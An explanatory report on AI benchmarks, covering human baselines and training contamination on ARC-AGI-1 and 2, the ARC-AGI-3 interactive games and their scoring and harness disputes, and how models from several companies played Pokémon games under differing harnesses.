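ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a human panel at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The two scores measure different things, so they do not show that people find ARC-AGI-2 easier. The 98% is the score of one person who tried all 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Another person scored 97%, and between them the two solved every task. The 100% means that at least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, out of up to ten who tried it, but no one person needs to have solved them all.

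A task can easily meet that standard even if most people fail it. If each of ten people has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 62% chance that at least two of them will. The designers also dropped tasks that fewer than two people had solved, so 100% of the remaining tasks were bound to meet the standard.

The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates the average person's score instead. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who attempted each semi-private task solved it, so a typical participant solved at most 53%. For ARC-AGI-1, the essay cites an independent study of 1,729 crowd workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For 99% of those tasks, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the task solved it, so a group's combined score is a much higher standard than its average member's score.

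AI systems reached the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 around the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. Even the 2026 winner falls short of the human panel's 100%, but nearly everyone who took part in the human tests would probably fall short of it too.

The human average may also understate what people can do. Participants earned $5 for each task they solved in 90 minutes, so they had a reason to skip the hard ones. Another possible explanation is that some puzzles have several reasonable answers. The essay raises this possibility and predicts that no system will ever pass 95%. Chen's score of 91.25% is below that limit, but it makes widespread ambiguity unlikely, at least on the private tasks. If half of the puzzles had many equally good answers, a system with two attempts at each would be very unlikely to score that high, unless it had learned which kinds of answer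 the designers prefer.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet designed the puzzles so that nobody could prepare for them, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that developers have found a way. They can ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden task will resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes this has happened with the leading commercial models, whether or not their developers intended it.

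The foundation's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as digits, and the foundation's prompt included neither the test's name nor which digit stands for which colour. But the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which correctly matches ARC's colour code. The model couldn't have worked out from the digits that 3 is green, so it must have learned this in training.

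That is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, but only weak evidence for the rest of the claim. The public tasks and discussions of them are widely available online, and a model could learn the colour code from a few pages. The quotation does not show that Gemini 3 trained on millions of artificial puzzles or had seen any hidden task, or how much lower its score would have been without the ARC material.

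Entrants in the 2026 contest could not have retrieved the answers, because they had no access to the private tasks and their systems could not look anything up. They could still practice heavily on similar tasks, and some did. Nguyen and Trinh, for example, trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own successful puzzle solutions.

But more training does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh also generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules and used them to train NVARC's model further. None of the versions trained on artificial puzzles did better than one trained on 1,920 real tasks. This is limited evidence against the foundation's claim, because NVARC's model had already been trained on millions of examples and the new puzzles did not look much like the real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in 10% of the artificial pairs, compared with 70% of the pairs in the public evaluation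 set.

Systems with little or no outside training give some idea of how much prior learning contributes. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the puzzles as images and trained a network only on ARC data. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the crowd workers' average. ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for such systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 8% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. They solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks by searching for short programs, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

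These systems are also far smaller than the winners' models, so practice alone may not account for the difference. But their results are more relevant to Chollet's original question than the winning scores are. A score of 91.25% shows that a system can work out unfamiliar rules in a familiar kind of puzzle, but not how much experience it needed, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. For this reason, Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the puzzles are still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, provided that researchers exclude large language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles.

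The ARC Prize Foundation recommends making hidden tasks differ in kind from the public ones, so that practice on one set helps less with the other. With ARC-AGI-3, it has moved from static grids to games without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* confirms that 2026 was the last year for ARC-AGI-2 as an official Kaggle contest. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

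## Puzzle games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games that come without rules, instructions or a stated goal. The best AI model at launch scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when the software kept only the model's notes. OpenAI and the foundation had already disagreed in public about which kind of setup gives a fair result.

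### Working out what to do

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". As in the earlier grid puzzles, players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement.

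In an invented game of this kind, the first screen shows a small yellow block, a grey wall, a purple cell and, behind the wall, an empty yellow outline. The player presses a key, and the block moves one cell to the right. A few moves later the block touches the purple cell, and part of the wall disappears. The outline has the same shape as the block, so the player guesses that the block belongs inside it. The player moves it there, and the second level begins. This level has two purple cells, each of which opens one wall but closes another.

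An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what counts as winning, whereas in the hypothetical Keyhouse benchmark it is given the goal of finding a key and a door. Every move it makes to work out the goal in ARC-AGI-3 lowers its score. The design guidelines call for at least six levels per game, starting with a deliberately easy tutorial. Later levels combine what earlier levels introduced.

The foundation tried to make the games differ from each other. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The foundation also tested every game with random play. Levels after the first had to remain unsolved through a million random steps. The general limit was one random success in 10,000 tries, though tutorial levels could be easier. Random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

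In the summer of 2025, developers competed on a preview version with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, searched without much understanding of the games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those. It scored 12.58%, about 25 times the best language model's score at the launch in March 2026, although the contest used different and far fewer games.

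Twenty-five of the final 135 games are public. The hidden games are split into two sets, as in ARC-AGI-2, with 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for the annual contest. The public games are easier, and their rules overlap little with those of the hidden games. To show that public scores prove little, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recordings of human players, much like the script that D'Oro and colleagues used on OSWorld. The foundation's official leaderboard never lists scores on the public games.

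### A score for economy of moves

The scoring rule borrows from SPL, the path-length score for navigation, but it penalises wasted moves more heavily. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more: level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, the weighted average is

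(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The game score is this average or a cap, whichever is lower. The cap is the total weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight of all levels. The benchmark score is the mean of all game scores.

Suppose an agent completes the first three levels of a five-level game and gets stuck on the fourth:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
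|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | – | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | – | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.03, and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 3.03 / 15 = 20.2%. This is below the cap of 6 / 15 = 40%, so the cap doesn't change it. The agent completed three of the five levels, or 60%, but its score is only about a third of that percentage. If it had played those three levels as efficiently as people do, it would have scored 40%.

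Because the efficiency ratio is squared, even a moderate number of extra moves lowers the score a lot. An agent that completes every level of every game but takes 26% more moves than the human baseline scores only about 63%. A low score may therefore mean that an agent is stuck, or only that it is inefficient.

The limit of 1.15 stops an agent from earning a huge score by finding a trick. The paper describes the maximum for a level as 115%, but the formula squares the limit, so a level can earn 132%. Fast play on some levels can therefore make up for slow play on others in the same game. If an agent takes 13% fewer moves than people on the last two of five levels, it can take nearly 40% more than people on the first three and still get 100% for the game.

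The foundation stops a run once the agent has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because testing can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. The effect is small for that level, but an agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so it also loses any chance of doing better on the later levels, which carry more weight.

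Only moves in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time and run any number of programs between moves without lowering it. The foundation publishes the cost of each run separately.

### How people scored 100%, or 48%

Ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among only those who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle move counts.

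ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the human score at 100%. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means at least two of each game's ten testers solved it, completing all its levels on the first attempt. Six or more people solved many of the games. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and sent back those that fewer than two people could finish. It also excluded testers who clicked through many games with little effort.

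A typical tester does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a human score that its models can beat, but the figure is plausible, because someone who matches the baseline on three of five levels and then gives up gets 40%. The average on the hidden games is probably lower, because those games are harder.

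### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The foundation gave two versions of the launch scores. Its announcement put "frontier AI" at 0.26% without explaining the figure. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%, which average 0.30%. The announcement may have used a slightly different set of runs, but both versions put the leading models well below 1%.

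GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model also finished five public games that no model had beaten before, and that it was tested only at high reasoning effort because the testing window was short.

From September the foundation published results for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own software interface, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are the main results on the semi-private games, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal give them:

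| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The results list does not show which harness was used for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%. The score most likely comes from an adapter, because the list shows the adapter scores for the GPT-6 models and Gemini 4 Argon.

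Several other figures for GPT-6 Astra circulated when the model came out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published announcement. Most of the difference comes from reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's table, the model with the adapter scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. The results list has 99.95%, which is probably the high-effort score with another decimal place, but OpenAI's 99.99% doesn't match any of these scores. For the standard harness, Chollet mentioned 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table has 62.7%.

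The more serious confusion came from comparing scores from different harnesses. Many reports, including TNW's first article, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

With adapters, the top models have saturated the benchmark, and GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all score above 99%. With the standard harness, there is still room to improve and the ranking is different. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points, although Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are practically level in the last column.

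The test also still separates cheaper models with similar scores on the older grid puzzles. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. The harness could explain some of that 70-point gap, but changing the harness alone has not produced a gap that large on the hidden games.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

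After launch, ARC Prize investigated why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored low, and described its method in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its researchers downloaded the moves and written reasoning from every public game the two models had played. They wrote down a correct strategy for each game, then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, level by level. Finally, they looked for mistakes that recurred across games.

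This analysis led OpenAI's researchers to examine runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, they also saw a model that spent a long time on every move and made little progress. But they traced much of the confusion to the official harness, which deleted the model's private chain of thought after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that came with them, but not the plan behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again after each one.

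The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64 × 64 screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the record could hold at most about 42 screens. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33, one of the public games. If a model played it equally well, the first screens of the level would be dropped from the record before the model finished.

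In the invented game with the purple cells, the model might discover on move 5 that one cell opens the left wall and closes the right one. If it did not write this down in its reply, it would have to infer the rule again from the record, and by move 60 the screens that showed the rule would be gone.

These findings complicate the foundation's analysis. A model that repeats a refuted idea may be bad at revising its beliefs, or it may no longer have any trace of the refutation. The written reasoning looks much the same in both cases, so researchers have to run the same model with its memory intact to tell them apart.

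### Keeping, condensing and testing what an agent has learned

OpenAI ran that comparison in July. It changed two general settings of its software interface and gave the model no game-specific instructions. The first setting keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, replaces the oldest material with a summary when the record gets too long. The summary can keep a rule the model discovered early, even after the screens from those moves are removed.

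On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says it wrote less because it no longer had to interpret each game from scratch at every turn. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

These results come from OpenAI's own runs on the easier public games. The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the hidden games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, so its 38.3% would probably also have been lower on the hidden games.

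Other harnesses let the model manage its memory with code. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with Python. The model can find, for instance, every move after which a wall changed, without rereading hundreds of screens. Faisal reports that the approach won first place in the 2026 contest for papers. The startup Symbolica instead divided the work among several agents. One kept the overall plan and never played the game, while others played and sent back short summaries.

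An agent that can run code can also write a game's rules as a program that predicts the next screen. It can test the program on all its past moves, and a single wrong prediction shows that a rule needs correcting. Once the predictions match the real screens, the agent can search for a solution inside the program and play only that solution in the real game. This lowers the move count used for scoring, which excludes reasoning and tool use.

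GPT-6 Astra did part of this without special instructions. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan ahead. The model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### Two views of a fair test

In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation argued that a general system should need no special support for a new kind of task. It compared this to a person walking into the testing centre with no preparation or tools. If models used a harness built for the games, the test would partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness. All models therefore received the same short prompt, with instructions to win the game and reply with an action, and a note that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

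The foundation also had evidence that tailored harnesses generalise badly. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

OpenAI replied that no one can test a model by itself, because any setup makes choices about memory. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they keep that reasoning in ChatGPT and in the coding tool Codex. A harness that deletes it tests the model under conditions few customers would use. The company recommended that anyone comparing models use the settings of its real products.

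Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he said general settings are acceptable if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He conceded that testing each company's models with different settings could make comparisons unequal, but thought this was tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and costs. The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and said it would publish both kinds of results from then on.

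OpenAI has the better argument on memory. The foundation's experiment with tailored harnesses is weak evidence about a general setting that stores a model's own thoughts. The human testers, whose results define the score, could remember their thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to start afresh from a list of their past moves.

The standard harness still measures a useful skill, because a model can do well in it by writing good notes. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that some models are much better at this than others. An agent may need the same skill when it hands a job to another agent or to a person. The adapter also preserves reasoning in a form that outside researchers cannot read, which makes it harder for them to explain a success or a failure.

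Some developers have built harnesses that go well beyond general settings. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. Outside developers can normally run their systems only on the public games, so the two results almost certainly come from different sets of games. The Duke harness performed unevenly on games it was not built for, so the Nvidia result is weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do with Nvidia's harness on the hidden games.

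### How much of the rise came from the model

Between July and September, the best score of an OpenAI model on the hidden games rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness added 55 percentage points, and giving Astra the adapter added another 37. By this count, the new model accounts for about 60% of the rise and the adapter for about 40%.

The split would be different if the setup had changed first. OpenAI's test on the public games suggests that Sol with its memory preserved would have scored no more than about 38% on the hidden ones. The setup would then account for at most 30 points and the model for at least 62. So the model probably contributed more in either order, but neither change alone would have been enough to reach 99.9%. Without its memory preserved, Astra missed more than a third of the points.

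The score exaggerates how badly Astra did without the adapter if its main problem was wasted moves. A system would score 62.7% if it completed everything with 26% more moves than people, but it could also get that score by using few moves in some games and failing others.

In the foundation's table, GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. TNW adds that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

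That last result suggests that retained private reasoning does not explain the whole benefit. A model that does little or no private reasoning has little to retain, so the benefit at that setting must come mainly from something else, perhaps compaction or a fuller record of the game. OpenAI's experiment with Sol does not settle the question, because its headline figures combine both changes.

More thinking also made the runs cheaper, because a model that needs fewer moves calls the system less often. The standard run cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort. With the adapter, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, or roughly $20 per game. Astra needed fewer moves than people but cost many times as much. ARC-AGI-3's score doesn't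 include cost, because the foundation chose to measure efficiency only in moves.

### Practice on similar games

Some of the apparent improvement in models may come from training on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the earlier grid puzzles, and it warned that developers could also train on artificial games in the style of ARC-AGI-3.

The best available evidence concerns Claude Opus 5, which nearly quadrupled the previous ARC-AGI-3 record in July. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and that it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar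 way.

Ning said the pattern fits training on data from this genre, though he cannot tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, answered that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning. A puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test how a model handles new ones.

Two puzzles are too few to decide between these explanations, and Ning's results don't cover GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. But the results are a reason not to assume that a higher score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects an equal gain in the ability to learn anything new. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop was also cautious when OpenAI presented GPT-6 as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

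### The contest for offline systems

The 2026 contest used the fully private games and allowed no internet access, so entrants could not use GPT-6 or Claude. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and that Yi-Chia Chen, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. In June, Tufa Labs had won an interim prize with a system named The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a small, freely available language model that plays by writing and running Python.

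Frieder's entry for the games uses the same language model as his ARC-AGI-2 entry. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short batches of moves. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The system does not adjust the model's weights during a game, so everything it learns about the game is in these files or in the text the model is currently working from. The system ran for nine hours on one graphics processor.

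Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard and the winner scored 72.56% in the final private ranking, but Frieder's system may not be better. If the scores of individual games typically differ from their average by about 35 points, an average over 55 games has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

These systems did better on modest hardware than GPT-6 Astra did with the standard harness, although their developers had months to prepare them for this one kind of game. They still scored well below the 100% needed for the grand prize, and even GPT-6 Astra's 99.95% would have been too low. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent with a perfect score, and nobody has claimed it.

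## Pokémon as a test of long play

An early Pokémon game takes an AI agent thousands of actions, often spread over weeks, while a level of ARC-AGI-3 takes a person a few dozen moves. In February 2025, Anthropic's best model got only as far as the third of eight gyms in Pokémon Red. By July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had finished FireRed, a remake of the same game, using only images of the screen.

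### Why a children's game became a test

The player walks around a large map, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, so the number of badges is a simple measure of progress. The last opponents are the Elite Four and a champion. Battles are turn-based and the game mostly waits for the player, so a model can take a minute over each move.

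The hard part of Pokémon is keeping track of a long task. In Red, for example, thirsty guards block the way into Saffron City until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on a department store roof in another town. The player has to remember the guards while exploring elsewhere, then realize that the drink will get them past. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that David Hershey of Anthropic chose the game to learn how Claude handles very long tasks. His project, Claude Plays Pokémon, became a public livestream in early 2025.

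### One turn of play

Hershey also published a simple starter program, which Qingze Hu describes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The program takes a screenshot, reads data such as the player's position and money from the game's memory, and sends both to the model. The model replies with buttons to press, the program presses them, and the next turn begins.

A full game is too long for a model's working memory, so harnesses also need a way to keep notes. In Gemini Plays Pokémon, a stream by the independent developer Joel Zhang, a summary replaced the list of recent actions every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, the agent condensed the summaries. In Hu's own harness, the model keeps a page of notes that it can rewrite at any time. After bumping into a ledge, it wrote that players can only cross ledges downwards, and it did not get stuck on one again in that run.

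### What each aid takes out of the test

Most projects gave the model more help than this:

| Aid | What it supplies | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the game's memory | Position, health, items | Read the screen |
| Text map | The type of each explored square and the number of visits | Recognise walls and remember places |
| Path-finding program | A route to a chosen square | Plan the route |
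| Puzzle helper | The rules of a puzzle | Work out the rules |
| Critic | Regular comments from a second copy of the model | Notice all of its own mistakes |
| List of objectives | The next steps in the story | Make long-term plans |

Tools with the same name can give agents different amounts of help. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Zhang's path-finder was another copy of Gemini with special instructions, so the model still planned its own routes, some of them 50 moves long. But his harness supplied most of the visual information. When Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game, the agent played about as well as before.

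These differences made early comparisons misleading. At one point in 2025, Gemini was well ahead after about 68,000 actions, while Claude had taken about 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* points out that both models read the screen badly, and that Gemini received more detailed labels and a text map. The term "vision-only" also needs checking, since Hu examined nine open-source harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots.

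### From the third gym to a finished game

The table lists Claude's early attempt and the main completed games. *Gemini 2.5* gives the hours for Pokémon Blue, and *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini's later games. The step counts for OpenAI's models come from TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, and MeinMMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* describes GPT-5's aids. The action counts for Gemini come from people who followed the stream.

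| Date | Model and game | Main aids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Game data, navigation tool | Third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Game data, text map, path-finder, puzzle helper, critic | Finished in 813 hours, about 106,500 actions |
| From May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue again | The same, with no changes during the run | Finished in 406.5 hours, about 36,800 actions |
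| 2025 | o3, Red | – | Finished in 18,184 steps |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | Goal list, small map | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| November 2025 | Gemini, Crystal | Tools for building its own helpers | Finished |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Marked walkable squares, zoom, stored screenshots | Finished |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | None beyond screenshots, according to Anthropic | Finished |
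| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed | "Vision-only" harness | Finished |

Claude finished a year after Gemini, with a weaker harness. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account by people who followed the stream, describes where it got stuck. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored a key on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches to get through, and Opus 4.6 overlooked the switches or took them for decoration, whereas Opus 4.7 recognised them.

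Anthropic published a time-lapse of Fable 5 playing a complete game of FireRed "with no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". It did not publish the harness, the number of actions, the cost or the number of attempts. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol's win only in passing, in its post about ARC-AGI-3.

Hu tested Anthropic's claim with a harness of about 800 lines. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and the game kept running while the model processed them. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, and the run to that point cost $65.40. This makes Anthropic's claim more credible, although the first badge comes early in the game, before the hardest mazes.

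### Single runs under different rules

Most of these results come from one run each, because long runs are expensive. *Research Notes*, an account of three models playing Red in 2025, estimates that 50,000 steps cost about $1,500, and one model might have needed that many just to get through an early cave. Luck can matter a lot in a single run. For example, Opus 4.7 threw away an item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier Claude models had used Dig to leave caves when they got stuck, which undid their progress on the puzzles inside.

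Developers also changed their harnesses during runs. Zhang added the puzzle helper after Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road and slowed down on the others. His second run used a fixed harness, so it is better evidence of what the agent could do by itself. In his FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he asks readers not to treat the project as a benchmark. No one ran full games with all three companies' models in one harness, partly because each of the main developers had free access to only one company's models.

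Even the action counts measure different things. If a character has to walk 30 squares, a model that presses one button per turn needs 30 actions, and a model that can queue ten presses needs three. GPT-5's 6,470 steps therefore do not show that it played more efficiently than Gemini, which took 36,800 actions. Comparisons between Claude models have the same problem. Opus 4.7 could queue more presses than Opus 4.6, and one viewer suspected that it pressed more buttons to make the same progress.

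Completion is a crude measure too. Opus 4.6 played most of the game about as well as Opus 4.7, but one type of floor tile kept it from finishing. Measuring only completion made a modest improvement look like a breakthrough, and it can't distinguish between models that both finish.

### Guides in the training data

Fans have written detailed guides to the official Pokémon games, and language models have learned much of what they contain. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models how to progress through four games. The models knew nearly all the steps for Red and Crystal, but fewer than 30% for Brown and Prism, two fan-made games set in new regions.

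The team then had the same agent, based on Gemini-3.6-Flash, play the games. On the first screen of Red, it planned to trigger a scene with a professor by trying to leave town. Within 100 rounds it had its first Pokémon, had won a battle and had reached the next town. In Brown, where the player has to find the professor in a neighbouring town, the agent searched the houses in the starting town, got stuck in a loop and never obtained a Pokémon. Brown's opening may simply be harder, but the plan in Red clearly came from memory, because nothing on the screen suggested it.

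Hu found similar evidence in Fable 5's notes. On turn 78, the model wrote that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel", an item that did not appear in the game until turn 219. Hu had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, so such an instruction is not enough to remove the problem.

In the same harness, Fable 5 failed to cross the first route of Crystal in 763 turns and three starts. Hu attributes this to less precise recall of Crystal than of FireRed. That may be true of the layout of individual routes, but Ashok and colleagues found that models recall the steps of Crystal's story almost perfectly. A single failure at one obstacle could also have other causes.

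Knowledge from guides can also mislead a model. In the remakes of Red and Blue, the thirsty guards want tea instead of a drink from the vending machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the versions and spent many hours in Blue looking for tea, an item that isn't in that game. For the second run, Zhang told it to act like a new player, which seems to have prevented some of these mistakes. Even with knowledge from guides, a model still has much to work out. Claude knew the general plot of Red but spent months on the boulder puzzles.

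### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest with a speedrunning track, in which all agents played Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, with the same 15 milestones and the same clock. Agents received the screen and some data about their team, but not the state of puzzles or the position of moving obstacles. The organisers ranked them by milestones reached, then by time, then by number of actions. The game ran in real time, so slow reasoning put an agent at a disadvantage.

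Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached all 15 milestones. Times to the end of the route varied widely:

| Player | Time (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner tested | about 0:18:00 |
| Heatz, the winning team | 0:40:13 |
| Average human player | 1:22:05 |
| Best entry that relied on a language model throughout | 1:29:17 |
| Organisers' agent with Gemini 3 Flash | about 2:24:00 |

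Heatz used a language model only for preparation. The model divided the route into small goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them with reinforcement learning. The agent could act much faster than one that reasons in words at every step. Another team, Deepest, finished fifth by time but needed 649 actions, compared with Heatz's 1,608.

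A common protocol also let the organisers change the model while keeping the harness fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished every milestone in their harness, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. A single run of a whole game is weak evidence for ranking models if one model's time can vary by a factor of three on the same short route. The harness also mattered, since models without one made practically no progress, and those in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code lost track of where they were in the story.

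The challenge solves the problem of different rules better than the other problems. Its route covers only one of eight badges, and Emerald is an official game with many guides.

### Measuring models that can finish

Agents that reach the same milestone can still be ranked by how much game time they take. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames of Pokémon Blue that pass before an agent wins the first badge. The human record is about 40,400 frames. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, so the fastest model took about four times as long as the record and the slowest almost twelve times as long.

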